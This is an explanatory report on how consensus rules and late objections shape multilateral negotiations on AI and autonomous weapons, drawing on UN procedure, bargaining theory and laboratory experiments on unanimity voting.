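# Consensus breakdown and last-minute vetoes in multilateral AI agreements

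## What consensus means and how negotiations end

Governments negotiate about artificial intelligence (AI) at a weapons convention in Geneva, in the United Nations General Assembly in New York, and at summits whose hosts issue declarations. In some of these bodies, a majority can outvote a reluctant government. Others decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes if no participant formally objects, so one government can block an agreement that all the others accept. The objection may come in the last session or the last hours before a deadline, when the text is complete and delegations can only accept or reject it. An objection at that point is in practice a veto, even if the rules do not use that word.

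### The decision rules

In a meeting that works by consensus, the chair listens to the discussion, gauges the general view of the room and asks whether there is consensus. If no delegation objects, the chair declares the matter settled, often with the words "It is so decided", according to InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties. The objection has to be formal, which InforMEA defines as an oral or written statement to the meeting that the delegation objects to adoption. A delegation can complain about the text without blocking consensus, but a request for a vote blocks it. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* gives an example in which 192 states agree on a text, one asks for a vote, and there is no consensus.

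In March 2013, negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, disagreed over whether a few objectors could block consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. According to DIPúblico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*, some delegations replied that acceptance by the overwhelming majority was enough, but the conference president ruled that it was not. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written by two UN disarmament officials, adds that supporters then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

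Unanimity is a stricter rule than consensus because every participant has to say yes. A single objection blocks a decision under either rule, but a delegation that dislikes half the text and stays silent blocks it only under unanimity. The UN Security Council issues press statements only if all 15 members agree, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), while its resolutions go to a vote. A vote can also be unanimous without there being consensus. In 2018, states reviewing the UN programme against illicit small arms approved their final document by 98 votes to none, but two delegations had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and forced separate votes on them. Ebo and Prizeman therefore do not count the result as consensus in the strict sense.

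Where the rules allow voting, an objection counts as one vote against the proposal. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a qualified majority is some higher share, commonly two-thirds. At their own meetings, the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty first try for consensus. If they fail, they decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting, and procedural matters by a simple majority. Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, also have a two-thirds rule, with a 48-hour wait before the vote. Ebo and Prizeman note that the conferences have never used this rule to adopt a decision.

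In 2017 the Netherlands refused to support the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, partly because the text conflicted with Dutch obligations to NATO. The conference adopted the treaty anyway, by 122 votes to 1 with 1 abstention. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection would have blocked it.

Under open signature, the host issues a text and each state chooses whether to endorse it. There is no collective decision, so a refusal means one fewer signatory but does not change the text.

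The main AI talks fall under these rules as follows:

- Conferences of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its expert group on autonomous weapons: consensus.
- The UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament: consensus where possible, otherwise a majority vote.
- General AI summits, including the one that produced the Paris declaration of 2025: open signature.
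- Summits on the military use of AI: open signature.

The CCW's consensus rule rests more on practice than on the treaty's wording. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears neither in the relevant article of the treaty nor in the rules of procedure. Article 8 provides for new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and states had adopted the convention itself by consensus. According to Caughley, some of the states that joined the consensus in 1980 did so only because their differences over the text were negligible, and they did not regard the matter as permanently settled. He accepted that a new protocol needs consensus but disputed that every lesser decision does, such as the choice between two competing drafts. In practice, the parties have applied the rule to procedure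 as well as substance.

### Why states use consensus at all

The usual defence of letting one government block all the others is that an arms agreement changes little if the states that own the arms stay outside it. Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with bringing militarily significant states into the CCW, and they observe that an NPT outcome opposed by the nuclear-weapon states might be impossible to implement even if every other party supported it. Governments also regard security decisions as more legitimate when nobody has been outvoted, and a government that could have blocked a text but chose not to has a weaker excuse for ignoring it later.

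Supporters of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons deliberately chose a forum with voting, and no nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations. This fits the argument for consensus but does not prove it, since those states objected to the treaty's aim as well as the procedure. Ebo and Prizeman support the claim that consensus makes compliance more likely with officials' experience and a set of cases, but they do not measure compliance under different rules. They suggest that the need for consensus varies with the subject. Rules on possessing nuclear weapons require the consent of the states that have them, while a humanitarian norm might win broad endorsement under a more flexible procedure.

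Habit matters too. Members of the prohibition treaty can vote at their meetings, but they have made every decision by consensus at the three held so far.

Mexico has told the General Assembly's First Committee that a few states use the consensus rule as a "veto power". Caughley makes a more practical objection, that the mere option of a vote "concentrates the minds of negotiators" and raises the level at which they compromise, because a delegation that might lose a vote has a reason to settle before one. If he is right, a body that adopts everything by consensus can still get better texts by keeping a voting rule in reserve.

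### From mandate to adoption

A negotiation starts with a mandate, the decision that tells a body what to produce, by when and under which rule. In 2023 the CCW parties told their expert group on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention once activated) to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase put off the hardest question, whether the instrument would be legally binding. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, records that the group was to meet ten days a year and was encouraged to finish before the end of 2025. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026) shows that it was still at work in 2026, in two sessions of five days each.

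Delegations then work through a draft in which square brackets mark the words still in dispute. In the expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the description of an autonomous weapon opens with a bracketed phrase that would limit it to the scope of the CCW. A draft can have few brackets and still be far from agreement. No brackets in that draft mark the dispute over legal force, because the mandate had kept it out of the text.

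The draft also includes the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", more commonly worded as "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Negotiators can bargain more freely under this condition because a government that concedes one paragraph in return for a gain elsewhere can withdraw the concession if the gain falls through. But the meeting cannot adopt the parts everyone likes separately, so a delegation that rejects one paragraph on the last day holds up the entire package, including paragraphs that nobody has questioned for months.

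When discussion in the full meeting cannot settle the remaining disputes, the chair writes a compromise text. This happened at a UN working group on cybersecurity that ended on 11 July 2025. The group had a mandate to act by consensus and had to finish a report setting up a permanent forum. Its chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, issued his text overnight, later than planned. The next day he told delegates that he had made only "surgical" changes to the previous draft and that each of them would find something to dislike. He did not intend to reopen the text, he said, because one amendment would lead to requests for many more. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records that Tunisia, speaking for the Arab Group, complained that a section on international law had disappeared but joined the consensus, and that Canada "profoundly regretted" the treatment of the same subject. The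 group adopted the report.

Gafoor's method depends on when the chair presents the final text. Presenting it in the last hours leaves delegations to choose between that text and none, whereas presenting it with days to spare invites amendments. A refusal also does the most harm in those last hours.

If the chair's text does not settle matters, the chair and the delegations that still object consult in private, and the talks may run past their official end. Both happened at the CCW review conference of November 2026. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that talks were still going after a 6 p.m. deadline, and Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* later described a huddle on a staircase. The General Assembly normally requires that members receive a draft the day before they act on it,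 but the meeting can waive this rule by an oral decision, according to the United Nations' procedural guide *Action Phase*. Adoption takes only seconds, as the chair asks for objections, hears none and declares the decision taken.

### The silence procedure

States can also reach consensus without meeting. Under a silence procedure, a text is adopted unless a state objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly turned to this procedure in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic stopped its plenary meetings. Its *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) set the minimum period for objections at 72 hours.

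The Assembly's president sends every member a letter with the draft and the exact time the silence period ends. If nobody objects, the president confirms adoption in a second letter, and members may add written explanations of their position. A member that objects writes to the president, who then informs everyone that "the silence has been broken" and may send the draft back for consultations. A revised draft can go through another round. The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) stated that no vote was technically possible under these arrangements, so an objection could not be overridden while they lasted.

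A body that decides by consensus usually needs consensus to adopt a different rule, which makes the veto hard to remove. In June 2020, for example, the president of the UN General Assembly circulated a draft that would have allowed the Assembly to vote while it could not meet. The draft would pass unless a member state objected by 10 a.m. on 19 June, and one did, according to the president's letter of that day (UN General Assembly, 2020).

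### Dissociation

A government that dislikes part of a text can let the decision pass while declaring that it rejects particular paragraphs, or even the entire outcome. Diplomats call this dissociation. The United States dissociated itself from four passages of the cybersecurity report of July 2025, over references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but did not block adoption. A milder option is an explanation of position, in which a state records its reservations without disowning the paragraph.

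Ebo and Prizeman see a risk in dissociation. If states may pick the parts they like, an agreement becomes "à la carte", and later negotiators are less likely to treat the passages from which a state dissociated as settled language to reuse. Dissociation saved a recent UN framework on ammunition management, but without securing the participation that consensus is supposed to bring. Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from the outcome, and Russia also proposed that the meeting's report record the absence of consensus. After long negotiation Russia withdrew the proposal, and the report stated that the group had adopted its conclusions "without a vote", leaving out the word "consensus". Russia has since declared that it does not intend to comply with the framework.

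### Four poor outcomes

Breakdown means talks end without the decision they were meant to produce. The 2022 NPT review conference ended this way when Russia blocked consensus on the final day over language about Ukraine.

Dilution means that everyone agrees, but to a weaker commitment. States planned to negotiate a binding instrument at a 2001 conference on small arms but agreed only to a political framework. Changing a single verb can also dilute an agreement. At the November 2026 weapons conference, some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, and the parties agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

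In a postponement, the participants decide to keep talking. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports this outcome after eight years of discussion on autonomous weapons. Postponement is easy to mistake for progress, especially when it comes with a new mandate, which may repeat the terms that produced the deadlock.

Partial signature occurs when a text is opened for signature and important states decline to sign it. Their refusal cannot stop the text, but it may limit how many states join. The United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* argues that their absence made other governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants responsible limits but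 fears that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit them.

### Three kinds of late objector

Some governments hold out to extract a concession, and will normally consent if the others grant it. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation. The parties met informally instead, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), a campaigner's account that describes the tactic as hostage-taking. A holdout has less leverage where the others can vote. In September 2024, Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, a broad UN declaration, and threatened to distance itself from the text. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to take no action on the amendment, and then adopted the pact.

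Other governments want no agreement at all. Concessions to them only use up time, because the objection then moves to another paragraph. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats at the November 2026 conference accused Russia of this and said American delegates, by contrast, were looking for acceptable wording. Accusations from opposing negotiators are weak evidence of motive. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, so others may also be content to see the talks fail even when only one objects.

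A third sort of government may want the deal but be unable to get it accepted at home, because parliament would reject it, a coalition would split, or an existing commitment stands in the way. The Dutch refusal of 2017 is close to this, although the delegation cited an alliance as the obstacle. It had announced at the start of the session which kinds of instrument it could not sign. More pressure during the negotiations does little to help a government in that position, but a reservation, a dissociation or a few months' delay might.

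These objectors are hard for the chair to tell apart. A government holding out for a concession gains by claiming that it cannot compromise, and a government opposed to any agreement can keep asking for amendments as if one more would satisfy it. The chair can offer the concession and see whether the government drops its objection, but there may be time to try this only once on the last night.

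## Bargaining theory on late vetoes

In a simple model, a late veto is likely even when every government is nearly certain to accept the text. Suppose that each of the CCW's 128 parties accepts a final text with probability 0.99 and decides independently. The probability that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 0.28, so the text would fail almost three times in four. For an even chance of adoption, each government would have to accept with a probability of about 0.995.

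Governments, however, coordinate in regional groups, as the Arab Group did in the cybersecurity talks of 2025, and many hesitate to object alone because a lone objector takes the blame. Acceptances therefore tend to come together, and a calculation that treats each government's decision as independent underestimates the probability of consensus. If the 128 parties accepted or refused in ten blocs, that probability would be about 0.90.

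The true figure can also be lower than 0.28. An amendment that wins over one government may lose its rival, so that one acceptance makes another less likely. Governments may also differ widely in how likely they are to accept. If 126 parties are certain to accept and the other two each accept with probability 0.36, the average is still 0.99 but the chance of consensus is only 0.13. In most meetings, assuming independence probably underestimates the chance of consensus, while assuming that all governments are equally likely to object overestimates it.

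The calculation also treats refusal as an accident, like the failure of a machine part, but a government considers what it could gain by refusing, and the chair writes the text with likely refusals in mind. Bargaining theory tries to explain these choices.

### A model in which nobody blocks

David Baron and John Ferejohn published a widely used model of group bargaining in 1989. They designed it for legislatures, but it applies to any group that has to divide a benefit. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and the group votes on it without amendments. If the proposal passes, the game ends. If it fails, a new round begins with another random draw. Players value a share received one round later at a fraction of its present worth, called the discount factor and written δ. With a discount factor of 0.9, a share received one round later is worth a tenth less.

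Suppose five players are dividing a benefit worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Before a proposer is drawn, they are all in the same position, so each expects a fifth, or 0.2, from a new round. Because that round comes later, the 0.2 is worth 0.18 now, and a player accepts any offer of at least that much. Under majority rule, the proposer needs two votes besides its own. It offers two players 0.18 each, leaves the other two with nothing and keeps 0.64. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, a set of study notes, gives the general formula for the proposer's share as 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n), where δ is the discount factor and n is the number of players.

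Under unanimity the proposer has to give the other four players 0.18 each, or 0.72 in total, which leaves it with 0.28. The veto helps the two players whom a majority would have left out, and their gain comes out of the proposer's share. But no objector can demand a very large share, because everyone else has a veto too. The proposer still gets 0.10 more than each of the others, which is what the group would lose by delaying agreement by one round.

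Neither rule produces delay. The proposer knows what share each member would accept and offers it to those whose votes are needed, and the others gain nothing by waiting. Squintani's lecture notes, *Advanced Economic Theory*, list agreement on the first proposal among the model's results. The majority version has some experimental support. An analysis co-written by Morton covers all the majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018 and finds outcomes qualitatively in line with it.

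The prediction depends on the ban on amendments, because delay becomes possible if players can amend a proposal before voting on it. A chair who declines to reopen a text, as Gafoor did in the cybersecurity talks, brings a meeting closer to the version that bans amendments.

The model also assumes that failed talks leave every player with zero, whereas governments often value the existing situation. If each of the five players valued it at 0.25, they would need 1.25 between them to accept a change, and there is only 1 to divide. The talks would fail whatever the chair did, and the players would be right to let them fail.

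Breakdowns in talks are harder to explain when there is a deal that everyone would prefer to no deal. Bargaining theorists have three main explanations. Participants may not know how much the others need, may have committed to positions they cannot abandon, or may answer to an audience at home that rejects what they would accept.

Lack of information alone can cause a breakdown, even if everybody behaves sensibly. Suppose that a chair has 10 units of benefit to distribute and one reluctant government to win over. The government knows whether it needs 2 units or 5. The chair does not, but thinks there is an 80% chance that 2 is enough. If the chair offers 5, the government will accept and the other participants will get 5. If the chair offers 2, they will get 8 if the government accepts and nothing if it refuses, which is 6.4 on average. The low offer is therefore the better choice for the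 chair, but one time in five the talks will collapse when an offer of 5 would have saved them. Asking the government what it needs does not help, because a government that needs 2 would gain by claiming to need 5.

### Why lasting deals are harder to close

With more time, a government can go without a deal to show that it needs better terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that can agree on either of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Once one side gives way, the states start to cooperate. Each is then tempted to cheat, but the threat of retaliation can deter cheating.

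Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily if they care about the future, because a state that expects to deal with the others again has a reason to keep its word. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but argues that it can make the bargaining harder. A state that holds out for better terms loses the same amount in each year of delay whether the agreement will last two years or fifty, but it benefits from those terms for as long as the agreement lasts.

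In one of Fearon's examples, each state gains 6 a year from its preferred deal and 5 a year from the other, compared with no deal. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the extra 1 a year is worth about 10 today, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. If the discount rate is 5%, the extra 1 a year is worth about 20. By Fearon's formula, the average wait then doubles from one year to two, and the chance of agreement within the first year drops to about 39%. The model has several equilibria, meaning patterns of play in which neither side gains by changing its plan, and these waiting times and probabilities come from the one in which agreement takes longest.

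The same reasoning suggests that governments settle quickly when an agreement will soon expire. Fearon observes that central banks usually need little time to agree on a joint intervention in currency markets, while border disputes and constitutional settlements after civil wars can take years to resolve. He does not claim that these comparisons test the theory. The cases differ in many ways besides the deal's duration, and nobody can directly measure how much a leader discounts the future. Still, a government that expects a treaty to fix the rules for decades has more reason to fight over one paragraph than one negotiating a declaration it can revisit next year.

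States have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement that nobody expects to hold. Fearon expects them to avoid serious talks or sign something vague instead. He describes the arms control talks of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, as not serious, especially on the American side. After satellites made it possible to count missiles, negotiators at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks argued mainly about which weapons to count and what each side would have to give up. A bitter dispute over wording can therefore be a sign that governments expect the agreement to bind them.

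In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal. Fearon lets this loss vary between 1 and 2 a year, where 1 is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal. At a 10% discount rate, a state with a loss of 2 gives way at once. A state with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a loss of 1.2 for about eleven. Holding out is convincing because a state that badly needs a deal would lose too much by imitating one that does not. The other governments can therefore learn something from a late refusal that they did not learn from months of speeches, but they cannot learn from it whether the objector wants a concession or wants the talks to fail.

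The main objection to this model is that it allows only two possible deals, while most disputes have room for compromise. Fearon acknowledges that if states know each other's interests and can offer any division, the standard models again predict immediate agreement. The two-deal assumption fits the last night of a consensus conference better than the months before, because on that night the real choice may be between the chair's text and the same text with one paragraph changed.

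The model also does not explain why concessions come so late. In its basic version, a state that has held out so far is as likely to give way on one day as on any other. Fearon looks for an explanation in the history of trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, deadlines that the negotiators set for themselves had little effect. The key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Congress had granted that authority, and the administration had not asked to extend it. According to a history of the round by John W. Evans, which Fearon quotes, the Americans put off their final compromise until they were sure they could get nothing more from the others. The others had hoped that Washington could not accept a failed round. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while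 they argued about farm subsidies.

A deadline thus seems to work only if the participants believe it is real. Evans adds that delay makes it more politically damaging to appear to be the government that caused the failure. This gives governments a reason to settle at the end, but it also rewards a government that can bear the blame, since its threat to refuse is strongest in the last hours. Two trade rounds are weak evidence for a general rule. Unlike historical cases, laboratory experiments let researchers vary the deadline while holding everything else constant.

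### Governments that answer to someone at home

In Fearon's model, each state is a single actor. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader who negotiates at two tables at once, with foreign governments at one and domestic parties, ministries, legislators and interest groups at the other. An agreement has to pass at both. Putnam calls the set of international deals that a government could get accepted at home its win-set.

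An agreement may need acceptance at home even when there is no vote or the country is not a democracy. Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A trade union can defeat an agreement with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with the agreed spending cuts.

A small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. Suppose two governments are negotiating over a number between 0 and 10. The first wants a high number but can get anything from 3 up approved at home. The second wants a low number but can get anything up to 7 approved at home. Any result from 3 to 7 is possible. If the second government's parliament now insists on 5 or less, the result has to lie between 3 and 5, which suits the second government better. But if parliament insists on 2 or less, no deal is possible. The American secretary of state used this kind of pressure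 in the Panama Canal negotiations when he warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

Negotiators can create such limits on purpose, for example by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Putnam quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that a negotiator may in this way take an immovable position that the other side cannot meet. Two governments may both do this, each expecting the other to give way. By the last night of talks neither can compromise, although both would have done so at the start.

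A win-set is smaller when people would lose little without an agreement, because they are more willing to reject one. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements for this reason and to bargain harder over them. Voting rules can also shrink the win-set. The US Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds, so 34 of its 100 members can stop one. Publicity can have the same effect by bringing in groups that care less about failure, which is one reason diplomats prefer secrecy. If Putnam is right about publicity, the attention that a conference attracts in its last days may reduce the room for compromise when negotiators need it most.

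Sometimes a government agrees to a deal in good faith and then cannot deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from the deliberate cheating that most theories of cooperation address. In the Kennedy Round, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs duties, but Congress refused to approve the change. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Satō likewise failed to keep a promise to President Nixon about textiles.

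Failures like these happen after the talks end, but the fear of them can cause a veto during the talks. A government that expects to lose the vote in its parliament may prefer to refuse the text now. The other governments may also hesitate to make concessions to a partner that cannot keep its side of the bargain. In Putnam's view, the fear of involuntary defection can damage cooperation as much as the fear of cheating. A threat of retaliation may deter cheating, but it does not give a government the votes it lacks. Involuntary defection is also hard to distinguish from cheating, because a government that dislikes the deal can blame its parliament. An election during the talks may change which deals a parliament would ratify, after the other governments have already built a text around the old win-set.

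Domestic disagreement can make an international agreement easier to reach. Putnam imagines a country choosing between deal A, deal B and no deal. If 45% of voters would accept only A, 45% only B, and 10% either, then each deal has a 55% majority over no deal. If 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, only A has a majority. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany, Japan and the United States all promised policies that a minority inside each government already wanted. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure helped these minorities win.

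Putnam presents the two tables as a metaphor that might lead to a theory, and his cases illustrate the idea rather than test it. Win-sets are hard to observe before a vote, and after any failed negotiation it is easy to say that they did not overlap. The concept is therefore useful for prediction only if analysts can estimate win-sets beforehand from parliamentary majorities, coalition agreements or public commitments.

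### When a fallback changes the blocker's mind

The other participants can deal with a blocker by offering concessions or by changing what happens if it refuses. Suppose a government gets 4 from a deal that includes everyone and 6 from no deal. Under a consensus rule, it will block the deal. The others could win it over by improving its terms until the deal is worth more than 6 to it, but this may require them to give up too much or undermine the agreement.

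Now suppose the others have prepared a fallback that lets them go ahead without the blocker, who would then get only 3. The table also shows the others' payoffs under two assumptions about how useful an agreement without the blocker would be.

| Outcome | Blocker | Others, if a smaller deal is useful | Others, if a smaller deal is not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with everyone | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| No deal | 6 | 2 | 2 |
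| Deal without the blocker | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the smaller deal is useful, the others would go ahead after a veto, because 3 is better than 2. The blocker can work this out in advance. Its real choice is between 4 and 3, so it signs, and the others never have to use the fallback. It would still rather have no agreement, which may matter later when it has to comply.

If the smaller deal is worth only 1 to the others, they are better off giving up after a veto. They may announce that they will go ahead anyway, but the blocker has no reason to believe them, so it vetoes the text and gets 6.

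In practice, the blocker may be unsure what the others would do after a veto. If it thinks they will go ahead with probability p, it expects 3p + 6(1 − p) from a veto, which is less than 4 only if p is above two-thirds. A vague hint about other forums is therefore not enough to deter it.

The example also depends on exclusion being bad for the blocker. Governments that agree to limit a weapon may benefit a government that stays out, because it faces weaker rivals and isn't bound by the limits. If the blocker got 7 from a deal that excluded it, a credible fallback would give it one more reason to refuse.

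Fearon also argues that in talks among many states, the risk that the others will settle without it gives a state a reason to stop holding out, at least if the agreement can work without that state. He cites the 1980s negotiations on the Single European Act, where France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves whenever talks with Britain stalled. A state that is essential to the agreement, as the owners of the main weapons are to an arms treaty, faces less risk of being left out.

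### Why states do not simply vote

Giving up the consensus rule may not work, even though it looks easier, because no authority can make a sovereign state obey a vote it has lost. Most models of voting assume that the losers obey. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) instead explains that an outvoted government complies only if it would lose more from the collapse of future cooperation than it saves by ignoring the decision now.

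*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003), the working paper behind the article, gives the model in full. Members repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, which succeeds only if all of them take part. Success benefits every member equally, but the burden of taking part is sometimes smaller than the benefit and sometimes larger, and it varies by member. The members choose a voting rule at the start, before they know which side of future questions they will be on. If a member ever disobeys a decision, cooperation ends for good.

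Suppose an agreement has five members. Success is worth 1 to each, and each member's burden from taking part is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.8. With three members in favour, the supporters gain 0.6 each and the opponents lose 0.8 each, so the group gains 0.2 overall. With only two in favour, the group loses overall. A simple majority is therefore the best rule for these members if everyone obeys it.

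An outvoted member can save 0.8 by refusing to take part. Its reason to obey is the value of future decisions, which is about 0.08 per round for each member under majority rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future rounds together are worth about 0.73 today. This is less than 0.8, so the outvoted member disobeys, the action fails and majority rule breaks down. Majority rule survives only if the discount factor is at least about 0.91.

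Requiring four votes out of five does not solve the problem, because the one outvoted member still saves 0.8 by disobeying and has slightly less future cooperation to lose. Under unanimity, the group acts only when every member wants to, so nobody has a reason to disobey, but the members gain much less, about 0.02 per round in this example. Maggi and Morelli prove the general result that the best rule members can sustain is the one they would choose with perfect enforcement if they value the future enough, and unanimity if they do not.

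The model predicts that majority voting will be easier to sustain among stable governments, in organisations that decide often, and among members with similar interests. Payments to the losing side also help, unless members care too little about the future. An organisation may use majority rule for technical questions and unanimity for high-stakes ones, because an outvoted member has more to gain by disobeying when the stakes are high. The European Union does something like this, with unanimity for foreign and security policy and majority voting for most other matters. Rules for powerful military or AI systems would presumably count as high stakes.

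The argument does not prove that consensus is the right rule for every negotiation on AI. Maggi and Morelli assume that members start out alike and do not know which future decisions they will dislike. Governments negotiating about AI know which of them have the most advanced systems, and they can often name the likely losers of a vote in advance. The model also leaves out Caughley's point that the mere possibility of a vote can push delegations to compromise. A General Assembly resolution may also influence opinion or later negotiations even if the states that voted against it change nothing.

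The most important assumption is that an action fails unless everyone takes part. Maggi and Morelli drop it in an extension where the benefit grows with the number of participants and those who stay out get none. If members do not value the future enough to obey a majority, the best they can do is let the willing act alone, provided there are enough of them to make the action worthwhile. Otherwise nobody acts. Before going ahead without a blocker, the other governments therefore need to know whether the remaining group is large enough and whether it includes the states whose participation is essential to the agreement.

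## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and deadlines

The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that a group will accept the first proposal, whether passing it takes a majority or a unanimous vote. Economists have tested this by having students divide real money. Under unanimity, the students rejected first proposals much more often than the model predicts.

### Tougher voting under unanimity

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and had each group divide £20. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and a computer then randomly picked the one that counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, where two votes were enough, and half under unanimity. They could not talk to each other, and they changed groups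 after each of 15 games.

Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, against 70% under unanimity. Some gap is expected because three people are less likely to agree than two, so Miller and Vanberg also compared how individuals voted on similar offers. In theory, a player who refused could expect about 30% of the money from a new round. When an offer was clearly better than that, about 90% of players accepted it under either rule. When it was about equal, having a veto made players tougher, and they refused 64% of the time under unanimity, compared with 48% under majority rule.

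Miller and Vanberg suspect that the difference comes from the fear of being left out. Under majority rule, the next proposer needs only one partner and may give the other player nothing, as more than three-quarters of proposals did in the last ten games. Under unanimity, every proposer has to offer everyone something, so it is safer to refuse. Refusing brought only slightly better offers, though. In the 22 cases where a player refused an offer and the group went on to a second round, the average offer to that player rose from 28% of the money to 32%. Because the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18, this was an increase of only 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76.

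The evidence for the gap in passage rates is modest. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Miller and Vanberg warn that their test treats votes as independent even though the same people voted many times. They found a gap again in a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014). Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. They had expected the gap between the rules to widen as groups grew, but it did not.

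In these games every player has a veto. In an experiment summarised by Miller and Vanberg, Kagel and colleagues (2010) gave a veto to only one player in a group of three. That player got a larger share, and the groups took longer to agree. A consensus conference may be closer to this version if only one or two delegations would dare to object alone.

### Players who lose less from failure

Governments differ in how much they would lose if talks failed. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) reports an experiment on such differences, in which 240 students in Bilbao divided 100 tokens in groups of three. After every failed proposal, there was a one-in-three chance that the talks ended for good. If they ended, each player received a disagreement payment that everyone knew in advance. The distribution of these payments varied, but they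 always added up to 60 tokens, so a deal was always worth 40 extra tokens to the group.

The table shows the share of first proposals that passed and the chance that a group would reach a deal before the talks ended. That chance is calculated with Miller and colleagues' formula, assuming the passage rate stays the same in every round.

| Disagreement payments | First proposal passes, majority | First proposal passes, unanimity | Deal before talks end, majority | Deal before talks end, unanimity |
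|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 46% | 91% | 72% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 78% | 30% | 91% | 56% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 79% | 38% | 92% | 65% |

Under unanimity, groups found it harder to agree when the payments were unequal, although they had just as much to gain from a deal. Under majority rule, the distribution of payments made almost no difference.

Part of the explanation is that the students cared about equal shares. When the disagreement payments were equal, a 34–33–33 split passed 85% of the time, while 36–32–32 passed only 57% of the time. The most common proposal, 40–30–30, was close to what the model predicts and passed 38% of the time. When the payments were unequal, most proposals fell between an equal split and the model's prediction, which was often too little for the player with the best alternative. Players with a disagreement payment of 0 offered the player with 60 an average of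 51 tokens, less than the 60 that player would get if the talks collapsed. The students made these low offers even though they knew exactly what the reluctant player needed, whereas bargaining theory often attributes breakdowns to a chair who does not know what a reluctant government needs.

Objectors made mistakes too. On average, players with low disagreement payments lost money when they were alone in rejecting a proposal, slightly if their payment was 20 and substantially if it was 0. A veto therefore does not prove that the objector has a good alternative.

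Miller and colleagues suggest that people make more mistakes when they lose less by making them. Under unanimity, a responder could expect to lose only about 7 tokens by refusing an equal split, whereas under majority rule, a partner offered 40 or 50 tokens stood to lose 12 to 22 by refusing. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because it does not fit the high passage rate under unanimity in the Oxford experiment.

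The decision rule also changed how much a player gained from having a good alternative to agreement. Under unanimity, the player who would be paid the most if talks failed earned the most. Under majority rule, the others left that player out more often, but it earned significantly less than they did only when the disagreement payments were 0, 0 and 60. A government that can do well without a deal thus has leverage in a consensus body, but in a voting body the others have a reason to build a majority without it.

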